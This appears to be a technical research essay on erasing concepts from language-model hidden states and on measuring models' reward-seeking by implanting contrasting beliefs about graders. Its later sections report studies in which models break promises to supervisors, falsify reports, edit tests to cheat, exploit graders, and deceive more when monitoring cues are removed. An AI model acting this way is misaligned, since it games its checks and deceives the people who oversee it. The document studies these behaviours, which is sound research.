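Each round of projection removes a dimension, along with anything else that dimension encodes. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) that a single projection along the difference between the class averages stops linear classifiers from recovering the concept about as well as 35 rounds do, and changes the rest of the space less.

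Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues explained why one projection can be enough in *LEACE* (2023), which is also the name of their method. They proved that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the label and every coordinate of the hidden state. For disapproval, let s = Cov(x, D), which points along the difference between the two class averages. Any linear eraser that sends s to zero will do, and LEACE is the one that changes the hidden states least, as measured by average squared distance. For a yes-or-no label it is

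r(x) = x − s · [a·(x − x̄)] / (a·s), with a = Σ⁻¹s,

where x̄ is the average hidden state and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the states. The vector a points in the same direction as the covariance-corrected probe described earlier. LEACE in effect uses that probe to estimate how much of the concept a state contains, then subtracts the corresponding amount of s. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and still left classifiers slightly better than guessing.

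Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, added protection for a second label. Their method, SPLICE, requires

P·Cov(x, D) = 0 and P·Cov(x, H) = Cov(x, H),

and makes the smallest change that satisfies both. The solution is

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW,

where W rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. After rescaling, the columns of U span everything at right angles to the covariance with disapproval. The columns of V span what the method keeps, including the covariance with harm. If the two covariances point in the same direction, as they do when the labels are coextensive, no solution exists, because P would have to send one vector both to zero and to itself. (Later papers, such as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026),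 call the method SPLINCE.)

Preserving the covariance does not preserve any extra information for a new linear probe. Theorem 2 of Holstege and colleagues applies to two erasers that send the same directions to zero but differ in what they do with the rest. Linear classifiers refitted after each eraser make identical predictions, as long as there is no penalty on large weights and each classifier has a unique best fit. This is because an invertible linear map turns one set of erased states into the other, so the classifier can compensate by adjusting its weights. The choice between LEACE and SPLICE therefore doesn't affect whether such a probe can detect harm, but it can affect the model's answers, because the model's later layers are not refitted.

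### The thousand passages after erasure

In the running example, the covariance with disapproval is 0.225u + 0.25v, so erasing disapproval removes the direction 0.9u + v, which gives harm (u) almost as much weight as disapproval (v). Before the erasure, the average harmful and harmless passages differ by 1 along u and 0.9 along v, a distance of 1.35. After LEACE, with the noise variance of 0.09 used earlier, the distance is 0.14.

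If the researcher fits the eraser on 250 passages of each kind, the covariance with disapproval points exactly along v, so the gap of 1 along u remains after erasure.

The table shows the average position of each kind of passage along u, measured from an innocent act. The first three erasers use the natural mix of passages, and the last uses the balanced set. The bottom row gives the accuracy of a new harm probe on the natural mix.

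| | Before | Mean projection | LEACE | SPLICE | LEACE, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condemned harm | 1 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Harm only (the nursery) | 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 5.26 | 1 |
| Disapproval only (the jigsaw) | 0 | −0.50 | −0.59 | −4.74 | 0 |
| New harm probe | 97.5% | 57% | 57% | 57% | 95% |

The three figures of 57% illustrate Theorem 2. SPLICE restores the average gap between harmful and harmless passages to 1.35, but only by stretching the surviving direction. This multiplies both the gap and the noise by 9.5 compared with mean projection, so a new probe does no better. The stretching also moves the nursery to more than five times its original position along u.

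The probe's 57% accuracy is an average of 55% on ordinary passages and 99% on conflict cases. It does so well on conflict cases because the surviving direction, u − 0.9v, is nearly ideal for telling the nursery from the jigsaw. A researcher who tested the erased states only on conflict cases would therefore conclude that the information about harm was intact, when testing only on ordinary passages would have suggested that it was almost gone.

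Nullspace projection does more damage here. With the covariance-corrected probe as its classifier, the first round removes the direction 0.59u + v. A second probe can still predict disapproval with 69% accuracy from what is left, so the method also removes the direction that probe uses, leaving nothing of u or v. On the balanced set, the first round removes only v, and the second probe does no better than guessing.

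### Disapproval that survives within each group

Linear erasure equalises averages over all passages together, so disapproval can remain detectable within subsets of them. After the natural-text erasure, a probe restricted to harmful passages still detects disapproval with an AUROC of 0.94, down from 0.99. Within both the harmful and the harmless group, passages that the holder disapproves of lie lower along the surviving direction. But harmful passages lie higher than harmless ones and are far more likely to be disapproved of, so the two effects cancel in the overall average.

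Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that gender could be hidden across a whole set of biographies and still be readable among the nurses. They suggested training each round's classifier on a single profession. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that the conflict is unavoidable. In the terms used here, their argument starts from the identity

Cov(x, D) = (average covariance within the two harm groups) + Cov(H, D) · (μ₁ − μ₀),

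where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average hidden states of harmful and harmless passages. Linear erasure sets the left side to zero. If harm and disapproval are correlated and the two averages still differ, the last term is not zero, so the covariance within at least one group can't be zero either. SPLICE does not escape this, since it keeps μ₁ − μ₀ by design.

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. They wanted to release image vectors that could help detect a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube. Among images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. On new patients, classifiers that were also given the diagnosis, including nonlinear ones, could detect the tube with an AUROC of up to 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis.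 Linear classifiers reached 0.606. LEACE also cut a linear probe's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the covariance within each diagnosis group. The linear probe for the diagnosis then scored 0.865, and the tube was about as hard to detect within groups as after LEACE. In the running example, the covariance within each harm group lies along v, so this method leaves every passage's position along u unchanged, even on natural text.

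TC-LEACE can complicate studies of the model's answers because it replaces the coordinate along v with the value predicted from the coordinate along u, rather than with a constant. At the noise level used here, that value is about 0.66 times the harm coordinate, plus a constant. If the model's later layers used only v, its answers would now respond to harm even where they hadn't before. Balanced passages avoid this problem because harm doesn't predict disapproval in them.

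### How damage grows with correlation

Kumar and colleagues proved that nullspace projection can go wrong even when the concept it targets is perfectly separable. By their Lemma 3.1, the probe that guides the projection may put weight on a correlated property even when this doesn't improve its accuracy. By Theorem 3.2, if a probe for disapproval also puts some weight on harm, the first projection makes coordinates that had represented only one of the two properties depend on both, and later projections can't undo this. If the probe puts all its weight on harm, the first projection damages the representation of harm and leaves that of disapproval unchanged. Each new probe direction shrinks the hidden states, and repeated projection can eventually destroy all the information in them.

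To test this, Kumar and colleagues built classifiers that did not use the concept they were about to erase. One detected whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept to erase was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Two others classified tweets, and the concepts to erase were the author's gender and race. They trained each classifier on examples with the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help it predict the label. A good erasure method should therefore not change the classifier's accuracy.

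Whenever the labels in the data used for erasure were correlated, nullspace projection eventually reduced the contradiction classifier to guessing and both tweet classifiers to below 60% accuracy. On artificial sentences, accuracy fell to 50% at every level of correlation, and fell sooner when the correlation was higher. Stopping at the first drop in accuracy wasn't safe either, because when the two labels agreed in 80% of the artificial sentences, the classifier at that point was more sensitive to the supposedly erased concept than it had been at the start.

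LEACE does not train a probe, so it avoids the mixing of concepts caused by the shape of the data near a probe's boundary. It still mixes concepts when their labels are correlated, as Holstege and colleagues showed with biographies. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise professors, erased gender, and varied how often "professor" went with "male" and "not professor" with "female". When the labels matched in 90% of cases, LEACE kept 7% of the squared covariance with profession, mean projection kept 0.1%, and SPLICE kept all of it.

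They then refitted the classifier with a penalty on large weights and tested it on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. SPLICE was more accurate than the other two methods when gender and profession were strongly related in the training data, but its advantage disappeared as the penalty shrank, as expected from Theorem 2. On the full dataset of 28 professions, where the link with gender was probably weaker, the three methods were about equally accurate after retraining.

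Erasing a concept from a frozen language model is closer to the test for harm and disapproval. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models sentences about people in various jobs and measured the odds that the next word was "he" rather than "she". Some jobs suggest a gender by stereotype (plumber) and others by definition (waitress). They tried to erase the stereotype score and keep the factual one, using three methods: SAL (the counterpart of mean projection for continuous labels), LEACE and SPLICE. Before erasure, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6 in Llama 2 7B. All three methods brought this multiplier below 1. The multiplier for the factual score was 15.7 before erasure, 5.9 after SAL, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE.

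So SPLICE made the model depend on factual gender more than it had before. When the researchers applied it to the last nine layers, the multiplier rose to 78. Stretching like that in the running example is a likely reason, though they did not test for it. If erasing disapproval with SPLICE made a model more sensitive to harm, the increase could be an effect of SPLICE itself.

### Nonlinear traces

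After the natural-text erasure, disapproved-of passages and the others have the same average along the surviving direction, but their distributions differ. A few disapproved-of passages (the jigsaw and similar cases) have very low values, while a few of the others have very high ones. A nonlinear classifier can use this difference, and so can the later layers of a language model.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, address this by learning a projection that makes the classes' whole distributions match, not only their averages. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep, which determines how much other information is lost. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, edit each hidden state separately. They train a small neural network to predict the concept, then find the direction in which changing the state would most affect the prediction. They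 move the state a limited distance, using only the part of that direction along which similar, unedited states vary. They repeat this many times, retraining the network every eight rounds. They expect such edits to do less damage because the altered states stay close to ones the model produces.

The tests covered 13 language models and three concepts: sycophancy, gender and the safety of a chatbot's reply. Each concept had a control that the eraser was supposed to preserve, such as profession for gender and helpfulness for safety. After LEACE, a new neural network could still predict the erased concept about 19 percentage points better than always guessing the more common class. Running MANCE on the same states cut this advantage to 1.5 points and lost no more than one point on the control. A variant with an extra preparatory step kept the loss on the control within three points in 37 of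 39 cases, and in those cases the remaining advantage averaged 0.0 points. A similar procedure without the restriction to natural directions left 6 to 10 points.

These figures make the results look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers chose the best round for each case using the same test data they reported. They also measured the results only with probes, so the experiments don't show how the models' answers would change. Safety is the closest of the three concepts to harm, but its labels record judgements of chatbot replies and may mix harm with disapproval.

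Correlated attributes were also harder to separate in a parallel test on photographs of faces. The same variant erased 39 of 40 attributes with at most one point lost on the five attributes least correlated with the erased one, but it stayed within that limit for only 19 of 40 when the controls were the five most correlated attributes.

Some of this damage is unavoidable, as the running example shows. Suppose an eraser removes every trace of disapproval from the thousand passages. Any guess based on the erased states is unrelated to disapproval, so it matches the disapproval label half the time. The harm label differs from the disapproval label in only 5% of passages, so the same guess can match the harm label at most 55% of the time. A perfect eraser that uses the natural mix must therefore make harm almost unreadable in those passages, even if the model stores the two properties in entirely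 separate places.

### Why a change in answers is weak evidence

Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing, in which researchers erase a concept and treat any loss of performance as a sign that the model was using it. The experiments of Kumar and colleagues contradict this interpretation, since their classifiers lost accuracy when concepts they had never used were erased.

The same mistake is easy to make with harm. Suppose a model's verdict depends only on harm, the coordinate along u. After a researcher erases disapproval with LEACE on natural text, the difference between the model's verdicts on a condemned harm and an innocent act falls from 1 to 0.07. The researcher concludes that the model was relying on disapproval, but the difference fell because the eraser also removed harm.

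A common control is to erase random directions instead. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues used this control when erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models, fitting each layer's eraser on states that earlier erasures had already altered. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction error was 0.66 bits per byte both originally and after random erasures, but it rose to 1.84 after LEACE and 3.26 after SAL. Removing a few random dimensions therefore does little damage, and the gap between LEACE and SAL shows that a concept's apparent importance depends heavily on the eraser. In the harm example, a random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions would barely overlap with u, so this control would not reveal the mistake.

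A better check is to erase disapproval from a classifier that cannot be using it, as Kumar and colleagues did. A researcher could train a harm classifier using only passages that the holder disapproves of, then apply the eraser. If the classifier's accuracy drops, the eraser is also damaging information about harm. Liga, Yu and Magnini found a small drop in moral preferences after removing a category direction. That result needs a similar check, although they took the direction from the model's vocabulary and not from correlated labels.

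Unchanged answers are not conclusive either. The model may still be using information about disapproval that is encoded nonlinearly, or later layers may recompute it from the word "soldiers" earlier in the text. Erasing disapproval at every token and layer makes recomputation less likely, but each additional erasure can also damage the model's representation of harm.

Fitting the eraser on balanced stories solves the problem of correlated labels, but it takes a lot of data. With 200 stories in four versions each, and hidden states of 4,000 dimensions with a noise variance of 0.09 in each dimension, the estimated direction for disapproval would have an expected cosine of only about 0.6 with v. Projecting it out would leave about 80% of the disapproval gap in new passages. Getting the cosine to 0.99 would take roughly 70,000 passages. The number needed is probably much smaller in practice,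 because real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions and comparing versions of the same story cancels much of the noise. To check whether the sample was large enough, the researcher can train a new probe for disapproval on erased states from stories not used to fit the eraser.

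## Changing what the model believes about who disapproves

Erasing disapproval from hidden states often removes some of the harm as well. An experimenter can avoid this by changing the model's belief about who disapproves instead of editing the hidden states directly. The act and its consequences stay the same, but the model predicts a different verdict on them. Ordinary text rarely provides pairs that differ only in the verdict, because a different verdict usually comes with a different act. Swapping the audience within a prompt, as in Dana's story, comes close, but it also changes the words the model reads.

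### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs about their grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. The team, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, wanted to know whether models do what their developers and users want or what the grader rewards. A model doing either behaves identically whenever the grader rewards what people want, so the researchers had to make the two conflict.

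The researchers changed what the model believed about the grader's preference through synthetic document fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on invented articles, memos and papers that treat a false claim as fact. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how an AI behaves, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. Stating the preference in the prompt was not enough, because a model might disbelieve it or recognise a test, as GPT-5.5 did in one trial before siding with the user.

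Early trials, which changed only one authority's preference, failed. In one, Højmark and colleagues took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and fine-tuned it on documents about a fictional EU regulation that favoured a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the regulation, and adopted the style. The researchers call this belief transfer.

Their solution was to fine-tune two copies of the same model, each on about 9,200 documents, half of them about the grader and half about a rival authority. In the first copy's documents the grader prefers option f and the rival prefers the alternative. In the second copy's documents the preferences are reversed. The measurement is

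gap = R(grader prefers f, rival doesn't) − R(rival prefers f, grader doesn't),

where R is how often the copy chooses f. A positive gap means that the grader has more influence than the rival. The researchers usually convert the rates to log-odds first, because a raw gap has little room to grow when a rate is already close to 0 or 1.

A gap near zero could mean that neither authority influences the model or that both influence it equally. The method therefore compares two sources of approval with each other rather than approval with harm.

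Most of the tests concerned Python style, such as whether the model builds a list with a compact "comprehension" or a longer loop. Neither choice harms anyone, so these tests change approval without changing harm. The rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The researchers included EU law as a control because they expected it to have little influence on coding.

### Models with known targets

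To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. For each version, they instructed the original model to serve that authority in tasks where the three disagreed, and kept the runs in which it complied. They then had the model's reasoning in those runs rewritten so that pleasing the authority appeared to be its own goal, and trained on the result.

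On short Python problems, the gaps favoured the right authority for all three versions. For the version trained to please the grader, the rate of comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between the copy in which the grader preferred them and the copy in which users did. But the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users in the other three tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version rather than the method, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its target least well. Its gap still moved towards users in all four tests, compared with the original model's. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change between two versions of a model than at showing which authority most influences one version.

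### A promise to a supervisor

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over each of the other authorities grew between the first checkpoint and the last, while the gaps among those authorities changed much less. The growth was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

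Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model needed a tool to finish a coding task, but could get the access it needed only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint was taught that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy was taught the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

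| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change in beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one. A similar difference appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

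The broken promise affects the supervisor the same way in both columns. A model that kept promises only to avoid harming the supervisor would break them equally often in both, so the late checkpoint's honesty evidently depended on which authority it expected to reward honesty. But the experiment didn't vary the harm, and a broken promise about a file-editing tool hardly hurts anyone, so we can't infer from it whether the same checkpoint would cause a serious injury to satisfy its grader.

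Both copies of the early checkpoint broke far fewer promises than the checkpoint had before fine-tuning, probably because the documents made honesty more salient. The documents also described situations much like the test. Both factors could distort the individual rates, but they are less likely to explain why the gap was so much larger at the late checkpoint.

The grader's advantage may have grown only because the late checkpoint mentioned the implanted beliefs more often. In the coding-style tests with alignment dilemmas, about 11% of its longest chains of reasoning mentioned them, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. The advantage still appeared to grow when the researchers repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, but this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses in each of these added tests. The evidence also comes from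 a single training run, with one fine-tuned copy for each condition.

### Training that rewards cheating

Redwood Research, another safety organisation, supplied two models trained on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the automated tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the average gap in comprehensions across the three rivals rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, it rose from 2 points to 15.

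The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the increase suggests that the models learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders as well as a particular trick. Redwood independently judged that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more thoroughly than Kimi, which fits the measurements. But the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to Kimi.

A model could become more responsive to its grader without becoming less responsive to harm. To check whether this had happened, researchers would have to vary harm in the same test. For example, breaking the promise could delete a stranger's only copy of a manuscript in half of the scenarios.

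### How models represent their graders

Højmark and colleagues cite several system cards, the long reports that Anthropic publishes with new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned earlier for hiding how it had reached an answer, Anthropic searched the training transcripts for unstated awareness of graders.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a more extensive search for signs that the model was thinking about a grader. Researchers sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and took the hidden states at 50 random tokens from each. A tool called a natural language autoencoder turned each hidden state into a short description, and a version of Claude judged whether the description concerned a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the model appeared to be thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor its own text had mentioned. In 0.5% of all episodes,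 it appeared to be adapting its behaviour to exploit a grader, though in some of these the prompt had mentioned grading. Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates, because both the descriptions and the judgements could be wrong.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (one underlying model with different safeguards) provided a second kind of evidence. The researchers computed directions from contrast pairs, comparing the hidden state at the end of the prompt "The Assistant is writing code:" with the state at the end of a longer version that mentioned training and grading. Transcripts that the first tool had flagged for grader awareness lay further along these directions than the other transcripts from the same group of coding environments. Grader awareness increased during training and was low in transcripts of real use within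 the company. These experiments used a different version of the model from the one released.

The researchers also looked for grader awareness with sparse autoencoders but didn't find it. They suspect that the autoencoders had no suitable features or that their method of labelling features missed them. Either problem could also make it hard to find a ready-made feature for predicted disapproval, which is probably at least as complex as grader awareness.

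They then subtracted grader directions from the hidden states while the model worked on coding tasks. Three habits became less common: presenting minor decisions as judgement calls, advertising its own good conduct, and declaring that it had followed the user's instructions. The reward for behaviour also fell, most of all when they subtracted the direction most specific to exploiting an AI judge. The solutions changed little, and Anthropic saw no egregious rise in misaligned behaviour. When they instead made the training prompts look more like real use, the same habits declined although grader awareness fell only modestly, so the habits also have other causes.

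So a representation of being graded affects behaviour that appeals to a grader. But being graded isn't the same as being disapproved of. Subtracting the direction may make the model less likely to consider a grader, without changing what it thinks the grader would condemn. The prompts in each pair also differ in words such as "training", so the direction may include more than the idea of a grader.

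A related experiment on Opus 4.8 subtracted directions for being tested or monitored. Deception, important omissions and cooperation with misuse all increased. In the scenarios with the largest increases, the model often still identified the problem in its reasoning, but then went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its answer. This could mean that the model still recognised harm but needed the prospect of scrutiny to act on it. The evidence is weak because subtracting unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, had similar but smaller effects. The intervention also made the model's output worse in general.

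### A proposed test for a harm direction

None of these experiments checked whether a supposed harm direction responds to disapproval. Contrastive beliefs could provide such a check, but the proposal below has no results yet.

The researcher invents two towns, Harrow Bay and Tillmouth, and fine-tunes two copies of an open-weight model on documents about them. In copy A's documents, people in Harrow Bay condemn cutting up old flags but don't mind cutting up old paintings, and people in Tillmouth have the opposite attitudes. Copy B's documents swap the towns. Both sets mention each town, act and attitude equally often.

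Both copies then read versions of Dana's story in which she cuts up a flag or a painting, her neighbours come from one of the towns, and the dye causes a rash or only tints the water. The neighbours never find out what she did. The table shows what they would think.

| Dana's act and her neighbours' town | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, Harrow Bay | They condemn it | They don't mind |
| Flag, Tillmouth | They don't mind | They condemn it |
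| Painting, Harrow Bay | They don't mind | They condemn it |
| Painting, Tillmouth | They condemn it | They don't mind |

Both copies read the same passages, and for each passage the neighbours condemn the act in one copy and accept it in the other. Averaging over the table therefore cancels out differences in wording. It also cancels out any general shift in either copy's hidden states, because each copy has two condemned combinations and two accepted ones.

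Before fine-tuning, the researcher trains a harm probe on the original model and fixes its weight vector w. The probe scores the hidden state at the end of each passage in both copies. Its harm response is its average score on passages with the rash minus its average on passages with the tint. Its disapproval response is its average score for condemned acts minus its average for accepted ones. In the running example, these responses equal w·u and w·v if fine-tuning leaves u and v unchanged.

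| Probe direction | Harm response | Disapproval response |
|---|---|---|
| Harm alone, u | 1 | 0 |
| Difference in means, u + 0.9v | 1 | 0.9 |
| Corrected, u + 0.59v | 1 | 0.59 |
| Disapproval alone, v | 0 | 1 |

The first three probes respond equally to the rash, so only the change in beliefs distinguishes them. The same procedure works for an SAE feature if the researcher compares its activations instead of the probe's scores.

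If a harm probe's output doesn't change with the town, that result is informative only if the model represents the towns' attitudes. The researcher also needs a disapproval probe, trained on balanced stories about other audiences. If its output doesn't change with the town either, the hidden states may not represent those attitudes at all.

The reverse experiment would change beliefs about harm. One copy of the model learns that a red dye causes rashes and a blue dye doesn't, and the other learns the opposite. The passages name the dye but stop before anyone bathes. Only the harm probe should respond to this change, provided the towns object to the cutting whether or not the dye injures anyone.

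The researcher can also ask each copy how acceptable Dana's act was. If the answer depends on the town but not on the rash, predicted disapproval affects the answer and harm does not. But this question may lead the model to report local opinion, so the researcher should also ask it to make a decision, such as whether to recommend the rags to someone else.

### When fine-tuning changes the representation

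Fine-tuning could change how the model represents disapproval as well as which acts it expects people to condemn. Suppose it tilts the disapproval direction v by 10 degrees towards the harm direction u. The disapproval response of a probe along u would then rise from 0 in the original model to 0.17. Swapping the towns wouldn't remove this error if both copies had the same tilt.

Højmark and colleagues assume that fine-tuning changes only the intended beliefs, but they did not compare the original and fine-tuned models on a wide range of unrelated prompts. For the harm test, the researcher could use Dana's original neighbours, the retired soldiers and landscape painters, as a check. If the probe gives similar readings for both groups in the original model but different readings in the fine-tuned copies, fine-tuning has probably changed the representation. Training several pairs of copies would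 show how much the results vary between runs.

The salience of disapproval is harder to control. Balanced documents give both copies the same amount of text about flags and condemnation, but far more than the original model was trained on. This could make disapproval unusually prominent in the hidden states and inflate the response of any probe that partly tracks it. The test is therefore better for detecting whether a probe picks up disapproval than for measuring how much it would pick up in ordinary use.

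Conversely, a model may learn a belief and fail to use it. Højmark and colleagues dropped two parts of the standard method that keep implanted facts from coming up too often, but recall was still low in some tasks. Dana's story gives the model even less opportunity to recall the belief, since the model reads a short passage and doesn't reason aloud. The model might also retrieve the town's attitude only in layers after the one the probe reads.

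Asking the model what it believes isn't always reliable, because it may answer to please someone. After learning that OpenAI's leadership and EU law preferred opposite coding styles, the version trained to please the leadership correctly identified EU law's preference only 27% of the time. When the researchers trained it on the EU documents alone, it was right every time. In some of the wrong answers, it recalled both preferences correctly and then gave the one it thought the leadership would want.

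A broader set of questions would help. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used eight tests to distinguish implanted beliefs from the truth, including multiple-choice questions, practical tasks that depend on the belief, and a debate scored on the model's final position. It found that training on reward hacks still caused wider misbehaviour despite beliefs implanted with synthetic documents. A belief that a model can state may therefore affect its behaviour less than a researcher expects.

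Changing what the model believes about disapproval could also change what it believes about harm. A model that learns that a town condemns cutting up flags may infer that the act hurts someone there, much as Schein and Gray would expect people to. A harm probe would then respond to the town because the model believes there is more harm, not because the probe picks up disapproval. To reduce this risk, the documents could attribute the objection to custom and have the residents agree that nobody is worse off. The researcher should also ask each copy of the model whether Dana's act hurt anyone, and treat the probe's response as ambiguous if the answers vary with the town.

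### Different kinds of approval

A grader's preference is only one kind of approval. A grader's scores change a model during training, whereas the people of Harrow Bay have no power over it. A model could try to satisfy its grader and ignore those people, or predict their opinions accurately without acting on them. In the o3 experiments, training greatly strengthened the grader's influence relative to the other authorities, but changed the others' influence relative to each other much less. That looks more like growing attention to the grader than a general desire for approval.

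The type of judge may affect a model's behaviour even when nobody specifies what the judge prefers. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes steering Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, along a direction computed from prompts in which either a script or a person would check the answer. Steering towards the script made the model more Machiavellian and more inclined to take violent actions, and steering towards the person had the opposite effect. The researchers replicated several of the results but are unsure how to interpret them. The model might expect a person to object to violence and a script not to notice it, or the script might suggest a setting, such as a game, in which violence is normal.

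If models represent different judges differently, a harm probe could be unaffected by the towns' opinions and still respond to disapproval from a developer or grader. This is a particular risk for probes trained on requests that a company wants its chatbot to refuse. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with documents about what graders penalise and what developers prohibit, while keeping each act's effects on everyone involved the same.
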